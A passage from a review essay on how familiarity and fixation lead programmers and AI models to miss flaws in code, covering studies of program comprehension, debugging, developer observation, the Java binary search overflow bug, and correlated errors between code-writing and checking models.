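*What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine, 2013) used the same kind of task to test whether code that defies expectation causes more trouble for experienced programmers. Its 162 participants read ten short Python programs and predicted exactly what each would print. Most programs had two or three slightly different versions. Participants averaged two years of Python and seven of programming in general, so "experienced" here means a few years of practice. Most took part through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs.

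The program that best fits the worry about expertise uses two lists of numbers. It first prints the numbers in each list that fall within a certain range, which are 8, 7, 9 for the first list and 1, 0, 8, 1 for the second. It then prints the numbers that the two original lists have in common, which are 8, 9 and 0. A reader might expect it to compare the shortened lists instead, which share only 8.

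Twenty-two per cent of people answered 8. One explained afterwards that comparing the shortened lists had seemed like the next logical step. Each additional year of Python experience multiplied the odds of this error by 1.44. By that estimate, about 12 per cent of newcomers would make the mistake, compared with 21 per cent of people with two years of experience and 45 per cent of those with five. The last figure is an extrapolation, because few participants had that much experience.

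In this program, people missed something plainly visible on the screen, and experience made it worse. But Hansen and colleagues looked for effects of experience in all ten programs, so a single result like this could be due to chance. Across all ten, people with more Python experience gave more correct answers.

Another program counts from 1 to 4:

```
for i in [1, 2, 3, 4]:
    print "The count is", i

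    print "Done counting"
```

In Python, indentation determines which lines belong to a loop. The last line is indented, so the program prints "Done counting" four times. With the two blank lines, 59 per cent of people thought it would print this only once, at the end, and 15 per cent made this mistake when the researchers removed them. Experience made no significant difference. The blank lines don't affect what the program does, but programmers often use them to separate parts of a program, and the words "Done counting" also suggest an ending.

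A third program starts with the number 4 and calls a function named `add_1`, then one named `twice`, then both again. It prints 4, because the functions change only their own copy of the number and never return the result. Anyone who trusts the names will expect 22. About half of the participants got this wrong. Experience helped on this program, with each year of Python cutting the odds of answering 22 by about 30 per cent.

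Hansen and colleagues also wrote a program that closely resembles conventional code with a flaw in it. It uses two familiar loops, one to multiply the numbers from 1 to 4 and one to add them up. In one version the sum starts at 1 instead of the usual 0, so it comes out as 11 instead of 10. The researchers expected this to mislead experienced programmers, but it did not. People scored 7.7 out of 10 on average with the wrong starting value and 7.1 with the right one.

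This is only partly reassuring. People who have to state the exact total will look at where it starts, but a reviewer can recognise the loop as a sum and go straight to the next line without being asked for the number. The students who filled in Soloway's missing line could also go by the general look of the program, and they did far worse.

### Errors that experts read past

Détienne's own research comes closer to code review. In a 1984 experiment, she asked experts to find the errors in a program someone else had written. They had trouble finding some errors where they strongly expected a particular value and didn't check whether it was there. She gives no figures, so it is unclear how often this happened. Still, the experiment is direct evidence that experts can miss a flaw in code because they know what the code ought to contain.

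Détienne adds that this should happen more easily when people read their own programs, since they have stronger expectations about what they wrote. If so, someone reviewing code written by another person or by AI would have weaker expectations, though a very conventional program could strengthen them.

She also studied how these expectations arise by showing experienced programmers a program one instruction at a time and asking what they expected next. A variable called `I` that holds whole numbers led them to expect a counter and a loop. When they saw it start at 1, they expected a later line that would add 1 to it.

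In two other experiments, Détienne asked experts to check a program for errors and then recall it. One expert remembered a "while" loop, the more typical choice in that situation, although the program had used "repeat". Another recalled that a stock-management program had a separate section for creating records, which such programs usually have but this one didn't.

These are single cases, and they concern memory. The expert may have read "repeat" correctly and changed it only when recalling it a few minutes or half an hour later. The mistakes do resemble those of people who saw a black three of hearts and reported a normal card. A reviewer who approves a change from a general impression, without rereading the lines, could make the same kind of mistake.

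### Holding on to a first explanation

Programmers who are debugging know that something is wrong, so they can't be satisfied with the program as it stands, but they may still settle on the wrong explanation. In *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, Vessey (1985) recorded 16 professional programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane as they thought aloud while looking for a bug.

The program was written in COBOL, a language for business software, and printed a sales report. It was meant to print the number of a branch, a salesperson or a customer only when that number changed. Vessey had removed one line that switched off a marker after each change. The report was therefore correct until the first change of branch (or of customer, in a second version), after which the program repeated the numbers on every line. The programmers received the code, some of the input, and both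 the correct and the faulty report.

Nine people proposed a total of 19 causes aloud. The most common, proposed nine times, was that the program failed to clear the old line before printing the next. The faulty report contradicts this, because the numbers would have repeated from the top of the page if the program never cleared the line. Only one person named the right cause as a hypothesis. The others who found the bug did so by working out how the program functioned.

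Four programmers became so sure of an early idea that they failed to understand the program properly or check their proposed repair. Three of the four overlooked signs that they were wrong. Two made one change after another in the hope that something would work. Vessey classed all four as novices, and none of the eight she classed as experts got stuck on an early idea. The experts' first guesses were no better than the novices', but the experts were less committed to them.

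This matches the chess finding that stronger players are better at letting go of a first idea. But Vessey labelled programmers as experts or novices from the same recordings, according to how smoothly they moved through the program and how seldom they went back to check something again, rather than by years of practice. The fastest programmer, who finished in under nine minutes, counted as an expert with only two weeks of professional experience. Her labelling criteria complicate the comparison with chess. A person who clings to a wrong explanation will go back and forth looking for support, so getting stuck could itself have led her to label someone a novice.

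The programmers' managers had also rated them beforehand, mainly by length of experience, and agreed with Vessey's labels in only ten of the 16 cases. The managers had rated four of the five people who proposed wrong repairs as novices. Those five included all four stuck programmers, so at least three of the stuck programmers were also novices by the managers' independent ratings. But the managers had rated half of the 16 as novices, so three out of four is only weak support.

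The observation that experts drop their hypotheses rests on three people at most, because at least six of the nine people who stated a hypothesis were novices. The other experts may have formed hypotheses and abandoned them without mentioning them. Or they may have put off guessing until they had read enough of the program, which would be a useful habit that a reviewer could try to adopt.

Getting stuck on a wrong diagnosis also differs from the Einstellung effect in the strict sense. Vessey's programmers were fixated on a suspicion they had not tested, rather than on a method they had practised, as Luchins's participants were. Confirmation bias describes the debugging case at least as well as fixation does.

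### When experience helps

The studies differ in what went wrong and in whether expertise made it better or worse:

| Task | What went wrong | Type of failure | Effect of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three student problems | Students reused one approach | Repetition, perhaps without any better solution | Unclear, because of the scoring |
| Python idioms | Developers kept an inferior idiom they could have replaced | Missing a better solution, closest to the Einstellung effect proper | Helped |
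| Filling in a missing line | Readers supplied the conventional line | Expectation | Helped overall, but unusual programs cost experts more |
| Predicting output | Readers followed the usual pattern, not the code | Expectation | Helped overall, but hurt on one program |
| Finding errors in someone else's program | Experts did not check values they expected | Expectation, which led them to miss a flaw | Not tested |
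| Finding the cause of a bug | Programmers held on to a wrong explanation | Fixation on a hypothesis | Probably helped |

Hansen and colleagues suggest that experience helps when people have learned to watch for a particular kind of problem and may hurt when they have not. For example, when a program defined its functions in an unexpected order, people new to Python took about 21 seconds longer, and this delay shrank by about 7 seconds with each year of experience. Real programs often define functions out of order, so programmers get used to it.

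The second program used a plus sign to add numbers and then, a few lines later, to join two pieces of text, so that "5" + "3" gives 53. This slowed down experienced programmers more than others, by roughly 3 seconds for each year of experience. Real programs seldom mix the two uses so closely, and experienced programmers had presumably come to rely on that. However, they were no more likely to get the answer wrong, so they may have noticed the switch and taken time to deal with it.

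Experts can also learn where a familiar pattern tends to fail. In a 1988 experiment that Détienne describes, she and Soloway had experts fill in missing lines of programs while thinking aloud. To check for unforeseen interactions between parts of a program, the experts ran it in their heads with actual numbers. They did this with odd programs but also with conventional ones, typically those that calculate an average using a loop and a counter. The experts seemed to know from experience that the counter was likely to cause trouble.

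## Observations of developers at work and one long-missed bug

Most of the programmers in these experiments worked on short, unfamiliar programs, and little depended on the outcome. Developers at work often know the system and can look things up or ask a colleague. These differences could make fixation more or less common than in the laboratory, so researchers have also watched developers doing their own work.

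Observation can show how fixation arises in real tasks, how long it lasts and what ends it, but it has no control condition. The chess researchers could change the position so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and see that the same players then found the shorter mate. Observers cannot repeat a developer's work without the idea that misled the developer. They must also decide what counts as a bias. A developer who tries much the same repair five times may be fixated or may have good reason to persist, and a recording may not show which.

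### Developers before AI assistants

Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale from the Trenches*, observed ten developers at a US software start-up for up to an hour each, before AI assistants were common. The developers, who had a median of two years' experience, thought aloud as they did their routine work. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file, changing a line or running a program, and marked each action with any of ten categories of bias that seemed to apply.

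The researchers counted an action as fixation if the developer held on to an initial assumption and did not adjust it enough to new or contradictory information. This definition is broader than the Einstellung effect, because the assumption can be a guess from a minute earlier and need not come from a familiar solution. For example, when one developer's query returned nothing, he suspected its syntax. He tried five variations without noticing that his programming environment had stopped working, although the editor no longer coloured his code. After restarting the environment, he had to try all five again.

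Chattopadhyay and colleagues found at least one bias in 953 of the developers' actions (46 per cent). Fixation was the most common bias, occurring in 477 actions. The developers later undid, redid or discarded 428 of these (90 per cent), compared with about 30 per cent of the actions with no bias label.

This contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers labelled the actions from complete recordings and could see how each attempt ended. An assumption that proves right looks like good judgement, so an observer may not label it. The problem is clearer in other categories, where the developers undid all 76 actions labelled "subconscious action" (relying on a tool without evaluating its output) and all 62 labelled "resort to default". Trusting a tool or keeping a default must sometimes turn out well, so the researchers probably applied these labels mainly when it hadn't.

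The large number of actions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because someone stuck on a bug often makes many small changes in quick succession, and each one counts as an action. The developer with the broken environment made 91 of the 428 undone fixation actions in under 12 minutes. Discarding a failed attempt can also be a normal way to learn what works, so not all the time spent on undone actions was wasted.

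Three of the researchers agreed closely when they independently classified actions as reading, editing and so on. However, they settled the bias labels by discussion, so it is unclear whether other observers would have seen the same biases. They acknowledged that they couldn't tell how many actions the work would have taken without any bias, so they looked only at the harm biases did and not at any time the biases saved.

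In the abstract of *Cognitive Biases in Software Development*, a shorter version of the paper, Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2022) mistakenly write that about 70 per cent of observed actions were associated with a bias. The correct figure for all actions is 46 per cent. About 70 per cent is the share among actions that developers later undid (759 of 1,104).

### Developers using language models

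Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) used a similar method with seven students and seven professional developers in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. During one-hour video calls, the participants thought aloud while working on projects they chose, then answered questions. They could use any language model, and most chose ChatGPT. All 14 typed requests into a chat, so the study mainly concerns people who asked for help with parts of their work, rather than people who reviewed an agent's finished changes.

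Of the 2,013 actions that Zhou and colleagues recorded, 808 involved a language model, for example writing a request or pasting in a suggestion. The researchers began by applying the categories from the 2020 study, which allows a rough comparison:

| | 2020 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Actions with a bias label | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| Actions with the fixation label | 22.9% | 14.8% |
| All actions that developers later undid | 53.0% | 25.1% |
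| Biased actions that developers later undid | 79.6% | 27.1% |
| Other actions that developers later undid | 30.5% | 23.3% |

Differences in the people, the tasks or the labelling, rather than language models, probably explain much of the drop in undone work since 2020. In the 2026 study, developers undid 29 per cent of the actions that involved a model and 22 per cent of the rest, so the drop was larger for work without a model.

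Zhou and colleagues then made new categories. With a cognitive psychologist, they reduced 239 biases, taken from Wikipedia's list and an earlier review, to 90 relevant ones in 15 groups. Under this scheme, 983 actions (48.8 per cent) counted as biased. The scheme also covers harmless behaviour, such as saying "thank you" to a chatbot, which counted as "humanization", so the figure doesn't mean that the developers reasoned badly half the time.

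Zhou and colleagues describe another figure, 56.4 per cent, in two ways. Their abstract gives it as the share of biased actions that involved a language model. In the detailed results, it is the share of actions involving a model that were biased (456 of 808). Those 456 make up only 46.4 per cent of all biased actions. Of the 1,205 actions without a model, 43.7 per cent were biased.

The new fixation category applies when people "anchor efforts on initial assumptions" despite new information, contrary evidence or a change in the task's scope. It includes anchoring, functional fixedness and the sunk cost fallacy (persisting because of the effort already spent). One developer pasted ChatGPT's code for reading a file into an online notebook and got an error. She blamed the notebook and repeatedly copied the same code into new cells until she realised that the file path was wrong.

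The next table shows the most common categories among actions that involved a model.

| Category | Actions | Later undone | Share undone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification: choosing a quick result despite later costs | 156 | 46 | 29.5 |
| Suggester preference: trusting an automated suggestion without evidence that it is better | 102 | 22 | 21.6 |
| Familiarity preference: choosing familiar methods or tools even when they work less well | 89 | 25 | 28.1 |
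| Memory bias: relying on what comes to mind most easily | 80 | 26 | 32.5 |
| Belief confirmation: choosing or interpreting according to prior beliefs | 77 | 26 | 33.8 |
| Fixation | 76 | 33 | 43.4 |
| All actions involving a model | 808 | 238 | 29.5 |

Fixation had the highest share of undone actions, but instant gratification had a higher number (46 against 33). Zhou and colleagues' introduction wrongly says that fixation had the highest number. Developers undid 43 per cent of the fixation actions and 28 per cent of the other actions involving a model. The reported p-value for this difference is 0.0075, which would not be significant after a strict correction for testing all 13 observed categories (0.05/13 is about 0.004). The 76 fixation actions also came from only seven people.

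Taken together, the 15 categories barely predict which work developers will undo. Developers undid 29.8 per cent of the biased actions that involved a model and about 29.0 per cent of the unbiased ones. Fixation may be a real exception, or it may only look like one because its definition requires some sign that the person was wrong.

Familiarity preference is the category closest to the Einstellung effect, and developers undid actions in this category about as often as any others. This is only weak evidence that the habit is harmless, because people undo only the mistakes they notice. For example, one developer asked ChatGPT for help with Google's cloud tools but then switched to a Python approach because he knew Python better. The switch added nearly two minutes to a simple task, but he never undid it.

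In another case, ChatGPT gave a developer a faulty suggestion for fixing a bug. When it later gave the right answer, he dismissed it, saying, "It seems like it's just providing the same thing again." His response resembles that of the chess experts who rejected a plan and then overlooked it once it worked again. Zhou and colleagues labelled this belief confirmation, though it could easily be called fixation on an earlier judgment.

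It is just as hard to tell from a recording whether people accept code because it looks familiar or because they trust its source. One developer pasted in a complete web dashboard without reviewing it. When it failed, he pasted in code from another AI tool, and he stopped after seven minutes, when a version ran without errors. He may have missed flaws in that version, but an hour of observation isn't enough to tell. Researchers can detect missed flaws in controlled tests with AI output, because they know which flaws the code contains.

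### Revising a wrong diagnosis

*A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice* (Li and Coblenz, 2026) aims to describe how professionals find bugs, not to count biases. Li and Coblenz observed seven developers and analysed recordings of five others who broadcast their work online. The 12 developers worked on 17 tasks in their own projects for about 11 hours in total.

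The developers spent an average of 57 per cent of their time building and correcting their mental picture of the system, and only 13 per cent writing a fix. They spent the rest reproducing the bug and checking the fix. Developers often returned to diagnosing the bug after testing a first fix, doing so in nine of the 17 tasks. This doesn't necessarily mean they had got the cause wrong each time, since a developer can also reject a fix as risky or badly designed.

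None of the developers stated a formal hypothesis and then tested it. They had vague suspicions, which they could drop easily. One developer suspected four causes for a form that filled in its fields wrongly, but checked none of them so as not "to jump to conclusions". This developer worked through the program layer by layer and eventually traced the problem to a piece of TypeScript syntax. Vessey's experts may have put off guessing in a similar way.

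Other developers checked their beliefs by running the code. One, looking for a missing icon, would read a function, remark that some data was "already loaded", then pause the program there to see whether it was. The developer worked this way for nearly two hours without solving the problem. Checking each belief helps developers drop wrong ones sooner, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find the right explanation.

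The longest task shows how hard it is to recognise fixation from outside. A developer spent two hours and 25 minutes on a fault that made part of an operating system freeze, including 52 minutes searching for the change that had introduced it. The latest version already contained a fix. The developer had some reason to keep searching, because another contributor had reapplied an old patch under the same description, which made the project's history misleading. With hindsight, though, an observer might call the search fixation on a wrong assumption.

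Familiar solutions sometimes worked. One developer recognised an error that a junior colleague had struggled with, suspected mismatched versions of a library and found a remedy with a web search. The whole task took 12 minutes. A count of undone actions leaves out successes like this, which are presumably why developers rely on familiar solutions.

Li and Coblenz found that developers tried to learn just enough about the system to fix the bug, as the economy theory predicts. Developers who misdiagnose a bug often find out because it is still there after the attempted fix, but a reviewer who approves a flawed change may not find out for years.

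### A flaw in a familiar line

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle item, discarding the half that can't contain the value, and repeating. If `low` and `high` are the first and last positions still in play, the usual way to find the middle was:

```
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

This is how anyone would average two numbers. But an `int` in Java has 32 bits and can't exceed 2,147,483,647. A sum slightly above that limit wraps round to a large negative number, which amounts to subtracting 2³², or 4,294,967,296. With a low position of 1,500,000,000 and a high one of 1,600,000,000, the computer gets:

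- 1,500,000,000 + 1,600,000,000 = 3,100,000,000, which is too large
- 3,100,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,194,967,296
- −1,194,967,296 / 2 = −597,483,648

No list has a position −597,483,648, so the program stops with an error. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the problem. The difference is 100,000,000, half of that is 50,000,000, and the midpoint is 1,550,000,000.

*Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) made the bug famous. Joshua Bloch had written the binary search in Java's standard library, where the bug remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The same mistake had gone undetected for two decades in Jon Bentley's well-known book *Programming Pearls*, although Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it. As a new doctoral student, Bloch had even attended a lecture in which Bentley asked the class to write a binary search and then analyzed a faulty attempt.

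A user had explained the cause and the remedy two years earlier, in a May 2004 bug report now hosted by OpenJDK, the open-source Java project. The report includes a program that searches a list of 1.1 billion bytes for its last item. The formula gives five correct midpoints, then a negative one. The user found the same mistake in two other parts of the library.

The case fits the idea that familiar code can hide a flaw. The mistake was in a short, much-studied algorithm, yet readers missed it, including some who were specifically checking whether the algorithm was correct. A reader who recognises the line as an average has little reason to ask how large the numbers can get. The line also gave the right answer in all ordinary use, which would have strengthened the habit of trusting it. Soloway's students similarly filled in the usual starting count of 0 without noticing that their program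 needed −1.

But other explanations would also fit. The bug appears only in lists of about a billion items or more, a size Bloch calls inconceivable in the 1980s. Some readers may have noticed the limit and sensibly ignored it. Ordinary tests also could not reveal the bug. In *Big.java*, a test file written for this bug, Buchholz notes that a proper test needs too much memory and suggests giving the program 25 gigabytes.

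People may also have missed the bug because they were thinking about mathematics instead of computers. As Bertrand Meyer explains in Communications of the ACM, numbers in mathematics can grow without limit, and the published proofs treated the computer's integers the same way. Bentley knew about the danger in general, since his original article asked how one would prove the program free of "word overflow", but he left that question out of his proof. A reader who made the same simplification would miss an overflow in a new algorithm too.

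The binary search bug's long life also doesn't show that people missed it because the code was familiar. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found many security flaws that were ten or twenty years old, and one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Subtle flaws can evidently last a long time for many reasons. The binary search bug is also famous because so many people missed it, and flaws in familiar code that a reviewer catches the same day don't become famous.

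To show that familiarity was the cause, someone would have had to give similar readers the same overflow in an unfamiliar calculation and find that more of them noticed it. The nearest thing to such a comparison is Bloch's own correction. His first fix for C and C++ still added the two numbers in a way that could overflow, and the C standard doesn't define what happens then. The fix was new and its readers had just been warned about overflow, but Bloch didn't correct it until February 2008, some 20 months after publishing it, when an engineer at Nokia pointed out the mistake.

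## How conventional AI-written code is and where its errors lie

The worry about agents is based on the assumptions that their code looks familiar and that its errors don't stand out. Researchers can test both by analyzing the code, without asking anyone to read it.

### Scoring code for surprise

A language model estimates how likely each token (a word, number or symbol) is, given the tokens before it. If that probability is p, the token's surprise is −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/32 has 5. The simplest models, called n-gram models, use only the last few tokens and count how often each token followed them in a large collection of code.

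The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Line | Probability of each token | Surprise (bits) | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `count = 0` | 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1.33 |
| `count = -1` | 1/4, 1/2, 1/32, 1/2 | 2 + 1 + 5 + 1 = 9 | 2.25 |

The second line scores as more surprising because programs rarely start a count below zero. But it was the correct line in the unconventional averaging program that Soloway's students had to complete, where the first line would have been a bug. The score measures how typical a line is of the code the model learned from, not whether it is correct.

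In human-written code, errors are related to how conventional the code is. Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) collected 8,296 bug fixes from ten Java projects for *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*. Buggy lines were more surprising than other lines, and became less so after programmers fixed them. Inspecting the most surprising lines first was about as cost-effective as using two well-known bug-finding tools.

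However, Ray and colleagues left out fixes that only added lines, since these have no faulty line to score. This excluded many bugs caused by missing code, such as a forgotten check. The sample also included only bugs that programmers had found, and odd-looking bugs may be easier to find.

### Repetitive but not always familiar

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 human functions in Python, Java and C with versions that three AI models had written from the same descriptions. The models, which date from 2023 to 2025, were DeepSeek-Coder 33B, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and an OpenAI model (GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C).

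The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones, averaging 6.6 lines against 12.8 in Python and 11.4 against 26.4 in C. Improta and colleagues suggest that the models left out error handling and unusual cases. They also trained an n-gram model on most of each author's code and measured how hard the rest was to predict, in bits per token. With names and values left in, the results were mixed. In Python, GPT-3.5 Turbo's code was slightly harder to predict than human code (5.26 against 5.06), while DeepSeek-Coder's was easier (4.31). When placeholders replaced all names and values, human code was the hardest to predict in every language. In Python it scored about 0.95, against 0.75 to 0.82 for the AI models.

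These models therefore use fewer distinct structures than people do. But a model can repeat patterns that a human reader might not find familiar. A language model trained on human code gives a better measure of how familiar code would be to that reader. In C, such a model predicted other human code more easily than code from any of the three AI models. Names may explain part of this difference, because functions from the same project tend to share them.

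Newer models may write more like people. Improta and colleagues also gave 600 difficult tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Its functions were 99 per cent as long as the human ones in Python, 95 per cent in Java and 79 per cent in C. *PROBE* (2026), a comparison of code-writing models, found that models producing more correct code also stay closer to the reference solutions in wording and structure. This is partly to be expected, since correct answers to the same problem often look alike, but it still suggests that code from better models will look more conventional.

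### Types of error

Improta and colleagues compared errors on this scale using static analysers, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. The analysers' warnings include many harmless oddities. For example, functions that never use one of their inputs accounted for 8 per cent of the warnings on human C code, 12 per cent for gpt-oss, 22 per cent for Qwen and 32 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder. The test probably encouraged unused inputs, because the models had to fill in a function without seeing the project around it. In Java, the most common warnings about human code concerned overly complicated control flow.

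The security warnings in C are more relevant to missed flaws. Human code had 29,164 warnings about buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, compared with 14,231 to 22,454 for the AI models. The AI models had more warnings about race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first (3,739 to 6,593, compared with 3,089 for human code). The flaw in the online-shop example is a race condition, and each line of such code may look normal.

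Claude Opus 4.8's code drew much the same types of warnings as human code. Its code had at least one security warning on 30 per cent of the tasks, compared with 23 per cent for the human versions, although the researchers had selected these tasks because earlier models did badly on them.

### Errors the model did not hesitate over

Ray's finding holds only weakly in the newer data. After allowing for length, Improta and colleagues found slightly more warnings in the more surprising human functions, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.06. The OpenAI models' code showed the same slight pattern. In Python code by DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen, the more predictable functions had more warnings (correlations of −0.18 and −0.14). These correlations are also weak, and repetitive code that triggers minor warnings explains much of the reversal.

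Running the programs gives better evidence of real errors. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) ran programs written by four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to the tokens it wrote, so high confidence means the code was predictable to the model.

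On one set of short problems, average confidence was only about 0.01 higher for correct programs than for wrong ones. In one example, a correct program that compared every pair of items in a list had similar confidence to a wrong one that compared only neighbours. On harder tasks that used many software libraries, CodeLlama's confidence was higher for wrong programs (0.956) than for correct ones (0.943). Overall, 6.5 per cent of its programs passed the tests, but none of the most confident tenth did. However, this result comes from a weak model with only 75 correct programs. On another set of problems, selecting CodeLlama's most confident tenth raised the pass rate from 46 to 66 per cent. Confidence can therefore help identify correct programs for some models and tasks, but Rathnasuriya and Yang found no measure that worked reliably across them.

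Some researchers have suggested reviewing code less closely when an AI model generated it with high confidence, and *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) repeats the proposal. The same paper cites earlier work showing that surprise varies less from line to line in AI-written code than in human code, which would leave fewer odd lines for a reviewer to notice.

According to *AdaDec* (2025), models are significantly less certain at the tokens where a program first departs from the correct logic. But *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found uncertain tokens to be a poor basis for predicting whether the whole program is correct, perhaps because many of them mark harmless choices. Both findings can hold, because if a program has twenty uncertain points and one error, the error may well be at one of those points while the other nineteen are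 false alarms.

Some errors in AI-written code repeat mistakes that programmers have made before. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) had models complete lines where human programmers had once made a mistake. GPT-4o reproduced the same bug 28 per cent of the time and wrote a correct or nearly correct line 32 per cent of the time. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) found that small open models also reproduced known bugs far more often than the fixes, especially if the buggy version was in their training data. Even so, the least probable token in a buggy line tended to have a lower probability than the least probable token in its fix, as Ray's result would suggest.

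### Fixation in the models

Researchers now give AI models a counterpart of Luchins's one-solution problem by changing a well-known problem so that its usual answer is wrong. The model's training takes the place of the practice that Luchins gave his subjects.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the obvious answer is right. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85 per cent on the originals and 51 per cent on the altered versions.

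The altered riddles are simpler, so added difficulty can't explain the drop. Familiarity probably explains it, since a model that had memorised a riddle did better on the original but worse on the altered version. People, by contrast, scored 51 per cent on the originals and 81 per cent on the altered riddles. But Fascendini and colleagues excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the comparison doesn't show that people resist familiar answers better than models do.

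None of these models used extended reasoning, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), reasoning models given simplified versions of known puzzles still gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes calculations with one condition changed so that the standard method no longer applied. Reasoning narrowed the gap for every model. But in the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned exactly the wrong numbers that the researchers had predicted from the standard method, a match that general confusion would be very unlikely to produce.

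The models' written reasoning suggests that they get stuck in several ways. In *MedEinst* (2026), a test of medical diagnosis, models sometimes failed to mention the decisive evidence, and sometimes mentioned it but chose the usual diagnosis anyway. More advanced models such as GPT-5 also invented explanations to make the evidence fit. In *TuringSpace* (2026), which used visual puzzles, reasoning models questioned a wrong early belief in 89 per cent of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5 per cent. This is fixation in the broad sense, because the beliefs did not come from familiar solutions. The chess players behaved similarly when they said they were looking for another mate while their eyes stayed on the first.

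In *AlgoBench*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) altered competition programming problems so that the original solution failed. For instance, they might raise the input size from 2,000 to 200,000, which makes a method that compares every pair too slow. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 92 per cent on the originals to 56 per cent on the altered problems, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 87 to 57 per cent.

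Song and colleagues also measured what share of the wrong programs reused the old method. Multiplying that share by the failure rate gives the share of all attempts that failed this way, shown in the last column below.

| Model and instructions | Solved (%) | Wrong programs that reused the old method (%) | All attempts that failed this way (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, write the code | 55.8 | 19.2 | 8.5 |
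| GPT-5.4, reason first | 69.9 | 18.1 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.4, with a similar original problem | 70.7 | 27.5 | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, write the code | 56.5 | 12.8 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reason first | 74.1 | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with a similar original problem | 72.1 | 17.7 | 4.9 |

Reuse of the old method accounts for only a minority of these failures. Many altered problems need a more advanced method, so they may just be harder. Luchins used a control group to check this, but researchers can't easily find a capable model that has never seen the originals. Song and colleagues warn that showing a model the original problem can increase reuse of the old method. These two models failed less often overall when shown it, so reuse rose only as a share of their failures. The results for both models come from just 52 problems, and stronger models have appeared since.

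### Editing a failed attempt

A model can also get stuck on its own recent work. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 short programming tasks and gave them up to eight more attempts at each task they failed. In one condition the model received only the task again. In the others it also saw its failed program, along with either a notice saying only that it was wrong, the test results, or the test results and an instruction to diagnose the failure first.

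Models that saw their failed program mostly edited it. Similarity between successive attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.30 to 0.38 higher than with fresh attempts. Between 33 and 68 per cent of retries were nearly identical to the previous program, compared with 2 to 14 per cent of fresh attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, eventually solved 75 per cent of the tasks with fresh attempts and 69 per cent in every other condition. Seeing the test results gave no detectable advantage over the bare notice.

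Adding solutions to other tasks made no significant difference, so longer instructions alone don't explain the harm. The harm also shrank as models improved. The 7-billion-parameter model still mostly edited its old program, but fresh attempts had no clear advantage (82 per cent, against 80 to 83). A better model's failed program is presumably closer to correct, so editing it is a reasonable strategy. The result is therefore weak evidence about the much larger models that current agents use.

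This is closer to fixation on a recent attempt than to anchoring, Verma's term for it. It differs from the Einstellung effect proper because the program the model repeats has never worked.

### When writer and checker share habits

Developers can ask a second model to check the first one's code. This helps most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20 per cent of flaws. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second adds nothing. In general, when each misses a share m and their misses have a correlation r, the share that both miss is

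m² + r × m(1 − m)

If two models each have a 20 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12 per cent. The same reasoning applies when one model writes code and another checks it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that two models from the same family share training data and tend to share blind spots, so a checker that sees only the code has nothing independent to compare it with.

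Models do make similar mistakes on other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. On one collection of mostly multiple-choice tests, models that were both wrong agreed about 60 per cent of the time, according to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). With four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Some of the excess may come from errors in the answer key, which would affect the most accurate models most.

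*When Does a Second Model Help?* comes closer to code review by comparing a checker in the same conversation with one that starts a new conversation and one based on a different model. It examines which defects the checkers miss, but not whether they miss them because the code looks familiar. It is therefore an inference that familiar answers cause shared misses, though a plausible one, since models reproduce known bugs and repeat standard answers to altered problems. Improta and colleagues also found that AI models' code resembles other models' code more than it resembles human code.

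Tests can catch errors that both the writer and the checker miss, because whether a program passes doesn't depend on what either of them expects. But if the same model writes the program and the tests, both may rely on the same assumption. For example, if the code assumes that two orders never arrive at once, the tests probably won't include a case where they do.

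## Experiments on people checking AI-written code and plans

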